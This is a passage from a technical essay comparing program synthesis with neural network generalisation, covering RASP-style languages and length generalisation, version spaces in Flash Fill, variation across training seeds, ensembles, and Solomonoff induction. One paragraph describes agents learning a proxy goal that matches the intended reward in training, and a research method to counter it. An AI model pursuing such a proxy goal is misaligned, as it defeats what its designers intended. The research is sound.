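Each row selects a single position, so the average in the third line copies the symbol there, and the result is "yeh". The program uses attention twice, and the second use depends on the first, so a transformer needs two layers to run it. RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer can't repeat a layer an arbitrary number of times.

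A RASP program proves that some setting of the weights performs a task, but training may find a different one. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on a counting task while also training its attention to match their program's. It reached 99.9% accuracy with similar attention patterns. When they compared programs with transformers trained normally, the similarity varied. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) points out that the patterns for reversal matched only in part.

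### Predicting which tasks extend to longer inputs

A transformer can apply the same weights to inputs of any length, at least if it doesn't rely on a separate code for each position. A transformer that has learned a general algorithm from short inputs should therefore also succeed on longer ones. This is called length generalisation, and transformers achieve it on some tasks but fail badly on others.

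Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed that RASP could predict which algorithms transformers can learn. They thought that RASP allowed too much, including arithmetic on positions such as `length - indices - 1`. A network could learn a code for positions that supports this arithmetic up to length 20, but there is no reason to expect the code to work at length 50. Their restricted version, RASP-L, allows a program to compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, and little else, and it uses only small whole numbers.

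They conjectured that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution is simple enough to write in RASP-L, and the training data is varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits it but fails on other inputs. They based this on a toy model in which training finds the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. A synthesiser that prefers short programs and uses RASP-L as its grammar follows the same rule.

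They tested the conjecture on seven tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program found? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median of 50% correct at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Copy a string without repeats | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
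| Sort | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy a string with repeats | No | Fails |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance with five extra symbols |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with five extra symbols |

The two copying tasks look almost the same to a person. When no symbol repeats, a network can find the next symbol by looking up where the current one occurred before and copying what followed it. When symbols repeat, this lookup is ambiguous, and the network would have to keep track of exact positions.

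Researchers already knew that addition and parity were hard for transformers, so the table alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhou and colleagues provided stronger evidence by using the conjecture to change the results. They put matching labels on corresponding digits, so that a program for addition could match labels instead of calculating positions. They also had some networks write the answer starting from the last digit, so that each carry depended only on the step before. Reversing the answer makes the RASP-L program much shorter. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, most runs with reversed answers were perfect once training included sums of more than 40 digits, while networks writing in the normal order failed completely. Normal order also has a RASP-L program, though a long one, and networks generalised with it after Zhou and colleagues added more sums with long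 carries to the training data.

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues compares two ideas of simplicity. A transformer had to output 1 if all of 20 bits were 1, but in the training data the last five bits were always 1. A function that ignores those five bits fits the data, and it is the simplest such function if simplicity means lowest polynomial degree. In RASP-L, one line can search the whole input for a zero, and leaving out the last five positions would take extra code. The trained transformer was right on every test input with a zero among the last five bits. Zhou and colleagues say that this result is specific to transformers and doesn't hold for plain feed-forward networks, as one would expect if each architecture has its own grammar.

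The conjecture's main weakness is that finding the shortest program is probably intractable. Zhou and colleagues classified tasks by whether they could write a short program for each one, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Programs that count

Proving that a program doesn't exist requires a precisely defined language. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, used C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang had introduced the same year. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with AND and NOT. For example, to check that brackets balance, it

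1. marks every position where closing brackets so far outnumber opening ones,
2. accepts if there are no marks and the two totals are equal at the end.

The string "(()))(" has three brackets of each kind, but the fifth symbol is marked, so the program rejects it. Parity has no C-RASP program. The language can test whether one count exceeds another, but it has no operation for finding the remainder when a count is divided by two.

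Huang and colleagues also explain why copying is hard. If an input of length $2N$ is split in half, the transformers in their theory can process the second half using only $C \log N$ bits of information about the first, where $C$ doesn't depend on $N$. That is enough to store a fixed number of counts, but copying an arbitrary string requires knowing every symbol.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each $n$, the learner considers the transformers that give the right output on every input up to length $n/2$ and picks one with nearly the smallest penalty. The penalty covers the number of layers, the precision, the size of the weights and attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer's penalty stays below a fixed bound for every $n$, and only finitely many distinct algorithms fit under that bound. Each wrong algorithm among them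 makes a mistake on some input, and the learner rules that algorithm out once the training lengths include that input. When $n$ is large enough, only correct algorithms remain.

A synthesiser would learn this way, by eliminating candidates in order of simplicity. Gradient descent does not work this way, and it uses only a sample of inputs. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long the training inputs have to be. Experiments are needed to determine whether the theorem describes real networks.

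Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The tests included eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. In a version of C-RASP with some access to positions, they found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. An automaton needs only two states to recognise one of those four, the set of strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last letter other than e is b.

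*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP the standard formalism for studying what such transformers can do. It also describes an extension, C\*-RASP, for tasks in which both the vocabulary and the length can grow. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) works out when the guarantee for C\*-RASP requires position codes.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They found a procedure that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program, so classifying a language no longer requires ingenuity. They applied it to 125 languages, trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near perfect for languages in C-RASP and collapsed soon after length 50 for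 the others. Training on ten times as much data did not change this pattern.

It can be hard to guess by eye which languages transformers will generalise on. For example, they generalise on strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa, but not on strings made of ab and aabb. Earlier theories did not explain this difference, whereas C-RASP can express the first language but not the second.

Two features of the experiment favour the theory. Yang and colleagues chose each network's settings by its accuracy on the longest test strings, which makes the failures more convincing but means the successes show what transformers can do more than what they usually do. They also removed position codes and inserted separators, so that a network couldn't simply read off the last symbol. In 2025, Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell had concluded, more pessimistically, that transformers fail on all but a smaller class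 of languages. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because Li and Cotterell tested only three languages in C-RASP but outside the smaller class, and trained networks to accept or reject strings rather than to track an automaton's state.

Parity on strings with at most 50 a's is a clear exception to the simple rule that a C-RASP program is enough for transformers to generalise. A program can express it by listing every even count from 0 to 50, but transformers still fail to generalise on it. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the size of the program. The list grows in proportion to $k$, the limit on the number of a's, whereas a program that checks for more than $k$ a's only needs to contain the number $k$, which takes about $\log k$ symbols.

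For two restricted versions of C-RASP, they proved that a number of examples exponential in the size of the program is enough. This number is polynomial in $k$ for the threshold task but exponential in $k$ for bounded parity. Consistent with these bounds, generalisation in their experiments was near-perfect on the threshold task and failed on bounded parity. The bounds are only upper limits, so they don't prove that bounded parity needs that many examples. The learner in their proof is an enumerative synthesiser, which lists all programs up to a given size and checks each against the data. For unrestricted C-RASP, no such guarantee is possible, because no algorithm can compute how long the training strings would have to be.

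So expressibility alone predicts too much, because any task becomes expressible if its inputs are limited in length. It is more useful to ask how large a program the task needs, and Zhou and colleagues included this in their conjecture by requiring a short program.

### Shortcuts in place of loops

A finite automaton can compute parity with just two states, even and odd, by switching between them whenever it reads a 1. In general, an automaton computes each state from the previous state and the next symbol, $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$. A transformer could imitate this by using one layer for each symbol, but transformers usually have far fewer layers than their inputs have symbols.

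*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies what transformers learn instead. It defines a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. One kind of shortcut treats each symbol as a function from states to states. One layer combines neighbouring functions in pairs, the next combines those pairs, and so on. This works for every finite automaton and takes seven layers for 100 symbols. Many automata have even shallower shortcuts, whose depth doesn't depend on the length of the input. Parity needs only one layer, because attention can count the ones and the feed-forward network can convert the count to even or odd.

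They trained transformers with one to 16 layers to track the states of 19 automata on sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The networks can't have memorised the answers, because they saw at most a million sequences out of at least $2^{100}$.

The transformer's accuracy on parity fell as the proportion of ones in the test data moved away from the one half used in training, and it dropped sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM made no errors in either case. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformer's feed-forward network has learned which counts are even only for counts that appeared in training. A sequence of 100 random bits nearly always has between 30 and 70 ones, so the training data has almost no examples outside that range. Consistent with this, accuracy was poor on sequences with unusual counts.

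A shallow transformer can compute parity for any fixed input length, even though C-RASP can't express parity. In the one-layer shortcut, the feed-forward network has to cover every possible count, so it must grow with the input, and no single network works for all lengths. A synthesiser whose grammar lacks loops would have the same problem. It could return a formula that fits every example, but it would need a bigger formula for longer inputs.

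### Writing steps down and repeating layers

A language model can get around its fixed depth by writing out intermediate steps. It runs all its layers again for each symbol it writes, with its earlier output as part of the input. It can therefore write the automaton's state into the text, and each run only has to carry out one step of the automaton.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write down the states this way, with attention biased towards recent symbols. The networks learned the step-by-step solution and made no errors on longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues labelled each bit and trained the network to list the labels of the 1s, with a plus or minus after each to record whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. After training on inputs of up to 40 bits, the network made no errors on 50-bit inputs in any run.

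Intermediate steps help only if they are easy to compute. Zhou and colleagues tried writing out steps for finding the most frequent symbol, in a format that seemed natural to people but needed a longer RASP-L program than the task itself. Accuracy fell, including on the final answer. This is good evidence for their conjecture, because people who hold the common view that writing out steps helps would have expected accuracy to rise.

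Writing helps models with far more than finite automata. Computational Complexity's *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) estimates that networks typically have about a hundred layers, too few to compute everything that an ordinary program can compute in a reasonable time. Models can get past this limit by reasoning in text or by writing and running code.

Another way to add depth is to loop, applying the same layers repeatedly. A looped transformer can take more steps on longer inputs without more weights. Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length is enough to express every regular language, including parity. But Yang and colleagues note that nobody knows which regular languages transformers of this depth would generalise on. Even if a looped transformer can express the right program, training might still produce a wrong one.

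### Larger grammars and larger networks

An important limit of the comparison between grammars and architectures is that a larger grammar often makes a synthesiser worse, while a larger network often generalises better.

In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) ran five leading synthesisers on 180 problems with six grammars, each containing the one before. The task was to find a loop invariant, a condition that remains true every time a program's loop repeats and that proves the program correct. The synthesiser proposes a condition that fits its examples so far. A checker either accepts the condition or returns a counterexample, which the synthesiser adds to its examples for the next round.

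All five tools failed on some problems that they had solved with a smaller grammar. One of them, CVC4, lost 21 problems when the grammar gained multiplication by a constant. Padhi and colleagues looked closely at another tool, LoopInvGen, and its results on one problem show what happens:

| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | Tests of equality | No solution | – |
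| Intervals | Greater than, less than | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Octagons | Addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Polyhedra | Multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials | Multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Peano | Arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

The tool found the same invariant with the Polyhedra and Peano grammars, but with Peano it first tried more complicated conditions that happened to fit the examples, such as one involving $x^2y > 1$. Padhi and colleagues call this overfitting and measure its risk by the number of programs that fit the examples but are wrong. Enlarging a grammar never reduces this number. They also proved that for any synthesiser of this kind, and any number of examples $m$ smaller than the number of possible inputs, a rich enough grammar contains a problem that the synthesiser can't solve with $m$ examples.

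When a larger grammar made LoopInvGen slower, it was mainly because the tool had more programs to search, not because of overfitting. The number of rounds rose in only 27% of these cases and stayed the same in 67%.

Larger networks also contain more wrong solutions, but this doesn't harm their results in the same way, and part of the reason may be how people score them. Padhi and colleagues point out that a synthesiser has to be right on every input, while machine learning tolerates a small rate of error. If this explains the difference, the advantage of large networks should shrink on tests that require an exact rule. Yang and colleagues found some support for this when they tried networks of up to 12 layers where smaller ones hadn't fitted the training lengths perfectly. The added layers didn't fix the failures on languages outside C-RASP. But scoring can't explain why large networks often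 do better than small ones on ordinary test data too.

A second possibility is that small networks could express a good solution but training fails to find it. In that case, many more training runs should let the best small network match a large one.

Adding a new operation to a grammar creates short programs for functions that used to need long ones, and many of these functions are wrong. Widening a network adds more units of a kind it already had, which gives every function more settings of the weights, and simple functions may gain the most. If so, widening a network shouldn't harm generalisation, but adding a new kind of operation sometimes should, as in synthesis. This explanation doesn't depend on gradient descent, so weights drawn at random from those that fit the data should also generalise about as well as trained ones.

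The most interesting explanation is the order in which a synthesiser tries programs. Padhi and colleagues' measure counts the wrong programs that fit the data but ignores this order. To reduce failures, they ran copies of each tool in parallel, one for each grammar up to the largest, and accepted the first solution from any of them. The wrong programs were still available, but the tools failed less often, and failures tended to decrease as the largest grammar grew. They got similar results from a single search that interleaves the grammars and tries roughly the smaller sets of programs first.

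A synthesiser can therefore benefit from a larger language if it still gives simple programs a good chance of coming first. Training might do something similar for networks by favouring small weights. A larger network can represent any solution of a smaller one with the extra weights set to zero, and it may also represent one with a smaller norm. If so, removing weight decay and anything else that favours small weights should shrink or reverse the benefit of size.

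## The set of solutions that fit the data

A synthesiser that stops at the first program that fits the data gives no information about the alternatives. Some synthesisers keep every program that fits, or a compact description of them all. This set is called the version space, which Tom Mitchell described in work published in 1982, and new examples can remove programs from it but not add any.

### Storing billions of programs

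Mitchell worked with hypotheses that output 0 or 1. One hypothesis is more general than another if it outputs 1 on every input where the other does, and possibly on others. Mitchell stored only the most general and most specific hypotheses that fit the data, rather than listing them all, because the rest are the hypotheses that lie between them.

Of the 16 functions that fit in the three-bit problem, the most general is three-way OR, and the most specific outputs 0 on all four unseen inputs. Every function between these two also fits, so the two are enough to represent all 16. The eight functions that tie for the smallest program can't be represented this way. Three-way OR is still the most general, but four functions are now the most specific, each of which outputs 1 on only one unseen input. Fifteen functions lie within these boundaries, and seven of them need larger programs.

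Lau, Domingos and Weld's *Version Space Algebra and its Application to Programming by Demonstration* (2000) builds complicated version spaces out of simple ones. Their system, SMARTedit, records a user's edits to a text and infers a program that repeats them. Suppose the user moves the cursor to just before "Section 4" and then to just before "Section 12". The user might have been looking for "Section ", "Sect" or just "S". Eight such strings fit, and SMARTedit stores only the longest and the shortest.

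The algebra has operations that combine these small spaces. A union pools two kinds of hypothesis, such as "go to row 5" and "go down two rows". A join pairs each hypothesis about the row with each hypothesis about the column. With 1,000 of each, there are a million pairs, but the system can store just the two lists of 1,000 if every row hypothesis that fits works with every column hypothesis that fits. Lau and colleagues call this an independent join. If some pairs failed even though both halves fitted, the two lists would include programs that don't fit the data. *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2003) reports tests in which SMARTedit could generalise correctly from as few as one or two examples.

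Gulwani used the same ideas in the spreadsheet synthesiser that became Flash Fill. Its programs build an output by joining pieces, each either a fixed string or a part of the input. An output of ten characters has nine gaps between characters, and a program may or may not cut at each one, so there are $2^9 = 512$ ways to divide the output. Gulwani's algorithm represents them all with a graph. It has 11 nodes, one for each position from the start of the output to the end, and 55 edges, one from each position to every later one. Each edge stands for a piece of the output, and each route from the first node to the last is one way to divide it.

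Every edge also carries a list of ways to produce its piece. If $w(i,j)$ is the number of entries on the edge from position $i$ to position $j$, the number of programs that produce the first $j$ characters is

$$N(j) = \sum_{i<j} N(i)\, w(i,j), \qquad N(0) = 1.$$

With ten entries on every edge, the graph would store 550 entries and represent about 24 billion programs. The lists are also compact, because extracting part of the input takes one rule for where the part starts and another for where it ends, and the two sets of rules form an independent join.

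When the user gives a second example, the synthesiser builds a second graph and keeps only the programs that appear in both. Suppose the user wants to turn "Roger" into "Mr. Roger". More than ten million programs fit, including many that copy the "r" in "Mr." from the name. A second example with "Simon" eliminates all of those, because "Simon" has no r.

A single wrong example can eliminate every correct program, and Lau and colleagues give the difficulty of handling noisy data as one reason why version spaces saw little practical use. Gulwani found a partial remedy. One user was abbreviating first and last names but misspelled "Kimberly" in an output. No program fitted that example together with the others, so the synthesiser put it in a group of its own. When it found no test on the inputs that would separate the groups, it flagged the example as a likely mistake and suggested the correct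 spelling. In neural network training, one wrong label changes the loss only a little, so no such remedy is needed.

### Ranking the programs that fit

A synthesiser that has the whole set can compare the programs before choosing one. Flash Fill first ranked small, simple programs highest. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) shows that this wasn't enough, because a program's size doesn't indicate whether a character should be fixed or copied from the input. In the output "Mr. Roger", the "r" in "Mr." should be fixed, even though the name also contains an "r". But when a user shortens "Mark Sipser" to "M.Sipser", the "M" should be copied from the name.

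A learned ranking replaced the hand-written one. It scores each program by a weighted sum of features such as the length of each piece, whether its case changes, and how common its pattern is. The training tasks had enough examples to tell which programs were correct. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights so that the highest-scoring correct program would score above the highest-scoring incorrect one. The other correct programs could rank anywhere, since one is enough to produce the right outputs.

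They collected 175 real spreadsheet tasks with five examples each, trained on 30% of them and tested on the rest:

| | Smallest and simplest first | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of examples needed | 4.17 | 1.49 |
| Tasks learned from one example, out of 123 | 0 | 91 |
| Tasks learned from at most two examples | 18 | 110 |
| Tasks that used up all five examples | 72 | 4 |

Both rankings chose from the same sets of programs, so the ranking alone explains the difference. The true gap is probably larger, because the count of examples needed was capped at five per task. However, the training and test tasks came from the same sources, and the learned ranking might do worse on unfamiliar ones. Still, a preference for simple programs did badly here, even in a language that Gulwani had designed for these tasks, and knowing what people usually want from a spreadsheet helped far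 more.

### Choosing the next example

A synthesiser can also request another example instead of relying on its ranking. In the three-bit problem, asking about any of the four unseen inputs cuts the 16 functions to eight, so no question is better than another. Among the eight functions with the smallest programs, asking about 110, 101 or 011 always leaves four, while asking about 111 leaves five if the answer is 1 and three if it is 0. Asking about 110, 101 and 011 is enough to identify one of these eight functions, whereas identifying one of all 16 takes four questions.

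Another option, which Lau and colleagues propose, is to take a vote among the remaining hypotheses. Five of the eight functions output 1 on 111. If we count programs instead of functions, nine of the twelve output 1, because three-way OR and parity have three smallest programs each. One could also weight each vote by the program's probability.

Gulwani's synthesiser highlights the spreadsheet rows on which the remaining programs give different outputs. It uses the graph to find these rows without listing the programs. If no row is highlighted, the remaining programs all agree on this spreadsheet, so it doesn't matter which one the user had in mind, provided that the language contains the intended program. Other synthesisers take two programs that fit and construct an input on which they differ. Gulwani considered this a poor match for spreadsheets, because the user would have to answer questions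 about inputs that never occur.

*Selecting Representative Examples for Program Synthesis* (2017) deals with cases where there are too many examples for the synthesiser to handle. Its method picks a small subset that is enough to specify a correct program.

### Training the same network many times

For a neural network, the counterpart of a version space is the set of all weight settings that fit the data. Training returns one of these settings and no information about the others. There is no known equivalent of Gulwani's graph for networks. The graph is compact because each piece of a program can be swapped without changing the others, whereas changing one weight in a network usually requires changing other weights too.

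Researchers can still sample the set by training a network repeatedly with different random seeds, which determine details such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early transformer language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run began with the same pretrained BERT, and only the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples varied.

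All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from the same source as the training data. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut of answering yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. The shortcut fails when subject and object trade places, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

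*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up that found that the networks relying on the shortcut and those using grammar lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found similar variation in image recognition. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on pixelated ones. The researchers also trained ten copies of a network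 that detects eye disease, and the copies' performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera.

This variation shows that the training data did not fully determine which rule each copy learned. If the data had led every copy to the same wrong rule, they would all have failed in the same way.

Small differences between runs can be misleading, however. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of the smaller version of BERT on another language task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples, so most of the apparent variation came from the choice of test examples. For the larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between runs. Test-set noise of this size can't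 explain a range of 66 points.

Keeping the best of many runs is the simplest way to exploit this variation, but it works only if the best run stays good on new data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested this for certified robustness, a proof that small changes to an input won't change the network's answer. The correlation between scores on two test sets was at least 96.6% for networks that read handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for networks trained on the Mars Frost dataset.

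### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. They designed the training data to fit two known rules. Every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, and every invalid string broke both rules, so a network could learn either one. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested.

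All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the test strings, most followed one of the two rules fairly consistently. A smaller third group answered according to whether the first bracket was an opening one. This rule can't be how they classified ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early in training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar inputs. All the networks in this group had one layer and were trained without weight decay.

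So training found only a few of the many functions that fit, and a program synthesiser that favours short programs would also narrow the choice. But the networks didn't always learn the rule with the shorter program. Checking for equal numbers takes one comparison of two totals, while checking for nesting also requires a check at every position. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, and those with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the seed and other settings. Weight decay favoured equal numbers in networks with one or three layers and nesting in networks with two. If weight decay pushes networks towards simple rules, which rule counts as simple must depend on the architecture.

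Larger networks may vary less between training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia language models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers, with ten training runs at each of five model sizes. At the smaller sizes, some runs never learned to do it. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs at each size learned to, though at different points in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) likewise found that, near the size at which an ability appears, runs tend to split into successes and failures.

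However, continuing a repeated sequence helps a model predict its training text, so training pushes every run towards doing so. The bracket data didn't favour either rule, so there is less reason to expect size alone to settle such a choice. In the study by D'Amour and colleagues, a larger image classifier with far more training data was more accurate, but its copies still varied much more on some distorted photographs than on ordinary ones. There is little comparable evidence about the largest current models because they are too expensive to train fifty times.

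### Ensembles and deliberate disagreement

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task. Comparing their answers is a little like Gulwani's highlighting, because disagreement suggests that the data don't determine the answer. D'Amour and colleagues compared pairs of their ResNet-50 copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Two copies disagreed on 51% of these, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs from the same categories. Part of the increase may simply be due to low accuracy, since the copies got only 26% of ObjectNet right and two copies that are both wrong can give different answers.

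The same approach works for programs. According to Chaudhuri, AlphaCode uses a neural network to write many candidate programs for a programming competition problem, groups those that behave alike on generated inputs, and keeps one from each group.

Agreement within an ensemble is much weaker evidence than agreement within a version space. All 100 of the networks that McCoy and colleagues trained scored between 0% and 4% on pairs with passive sentences, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", so an ensemble of them would have agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answers. All 100 also gave the wrong answer on 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test examples, though some of those examples were arguably mislabeled.

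Agreement between training runs can be misleading because every run has the same biases. In the small network for the three-bit problem, gradient descent leaves the weight $b$ at its starting value, and the network outputs 1 on an input with two ones whenever $b$ is above $-1.5$. If the starting values come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, $b$ is practically never below $-1.5$, so a thousand runs would all output 1. With a standard deviation of 1, about 7% would output 0. The data are the same in both cases and don't determine the output, so the amount of disagreement depends on how the engineer chose the starting weights.

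A possible remedy is to train networks to disagree. In the three-bit problem, one could train a second network on the same four examples and add a term to its loss that rewards the opposite answer on 110. This term would favour a lower $b$, so gradient descent could find a function that the first thousand runs missed. Teney and colleagues reported that training a deliberately diverse set of models finds solutions that generalise better outside the training distribution. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) cites their work and also uses several hypotheses to deal with ambiguous data.

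Disagreement between solutions is easy to produce, though, and most of it is meaningless. Large networks can fit even random labels, so their full version space includes solutions that give every possible answer on any new input. Gulwani's highlighting is informative because the language excludes most functions. For networks, the useful set is the much smaller set of plausible solutions, and someone has to decide what counts as plausible. If the networks are pushed too little to disagree, they all make the same mistake, and if they are pushed too much, they disagree about everything.

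Choosing among even a good set of alternatives requires further evidence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to get such evidence while training agents that learn from rewards. An agent may learn a proxy goal that earns the same reward as the intended one in nearly every training situation. The paper proposes training the agent in "distinguishing levels", where the two goals lead to different behaviour. No one needs to know the proxy goal or these levels in advance, but the reward must be reliable in them. If no such level is available before deployment, the method may need other assumptions.

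Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a network had learned from its attention on ordinary strings, without using an example that distinguished between the possible rules. In some networks, certain attention heads picked out the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings. But disabling the heads showed that some of them worked against the rule, so they helped predict what the network had learned but were not the mechanism that carried it out.

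## Program length and the size of network weights

A synthesiser that finds many programs fitting the data still has to weigh them against one another. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed giving a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. A trained network has no length in this sense, but two recent theorems connect the size of its weights to the length of a program or the size of a circuit.

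### Weighting programs by length

Suppose programs are strings of bits for a universal machine, which can run any program, and no program is the beginning of another. If coin flips determine the machine's input bits, they spell out a given program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, which is the program's weight. The weights of all programs therefore add up to at most 1. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 30-bit program has a weight of about one billionth.

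Solomonoff induction uses these weights to predict a sequence of bits one at a time. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents it as a mixture of predictors, each of which is a program that assigns a probability to the next bit. If predictor $i$ has length $\ell_i$ and gave the sequence $x$ the probability $\nu_i(x)$, the mixture gives it

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\,\nu_i(x).$$

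The mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, so predictors that did well so far count for more. (Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1.)

The guarantee concerns the total loss. On each bit, a predictor loses $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, which is 0 if it was certain and right, and 1 if it gave that bit a probability of one half. Since $\xi(x)$ is a sum that includes the term $2^{-\ell_i}\nu_i(x)$, it is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms gives

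$$L_\xi(x) - L_i(x) \le \ell_i .$$

On any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the predictor's length in bits. If a 100-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly, the mixture loses at most 100 bits in total. It can therefore give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, even if the sequence is billions of bits long.

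Many programs can compute the same predictor, and the shortest one gives the best bound. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of $n$ bits can be shortened by more than ten bits. Random labels for a set of photographs almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of labels.

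An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows why no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor's log loss is then at least one bit at every step, but a second program can predict the sequence perfectly by running the first. Therefore, no computable predictor can keep its total loss within a constant of that of every other computable predictor. One can approximate Solomonoff's mixture by limiting the length and running time of its programs, but each approximation fails on some computable sequences.

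### Paying for exceptions

Solomonoff's mixture keeps every program, whereas a synthesiser usually has to return one. A two-part description gives a rule for choosing it. The first part describes a hypothesis $f$, the second describes the data with the help of $f$, and the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total

$$C(f) = K(f) - \log_2 P(\text{data} \mid f).$$

Suppose a rule correctly predicts 990 of 1,000 labels, each 0 or 1. If we assume each label agrees with the rule with probability 99%, encoding takes about 0.015 bits for each label that agrees and 6.6 bits for each exception, or about 81 bits in total. Listing the labels without a rule takes 1,000 bits, so the rule shortens the description if it can be written in fewer than about 919 bits. In Gulwani's spreadsheet synthesiser, one misspelled name eliminated every correct program. With a two-part description, the correct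 program remains a candidate and the mistake adds a few bits.

The second part, $-\log_2 P(\text{data} \mid f)$, is the cross-entropy loss used to train networks, summed over the examples and measured in bits. This loss penalizes errors but not the complexity of the hypothesis, so training on it alone lacks a counterpart of $K(f)$.

The number of weights can't be the network's counterpart to program length, because it is the same whether the network learns true or random labels. The number of non-zero weights does differ between solutions, but it changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. The weight norm changes smoothly, and weight decay already penalises it. Varma and colleagues also argued that in modular addition, once there is enough data, the general circuit needs a smaller norm than memorising the answers does. Whether a small norm goes with a short program in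 general is a mathematical question.

### Translating between weights and programs

In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves that the minimum weight norm corresponds to the length of the shortest program for a looped transformer, a network that repeats its layers until it signals that it has finished. The network gains a blank position at every step, so it never runs out of memory. Its weights are whole multiples of a fixed number $\delta$, up to a fixed maximum. Without this restriction, the correspondence would fail, because a single real-valued weight could hold infinitely many digits.

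The theorem states that for any computable function $f$ that gives an output on every input,

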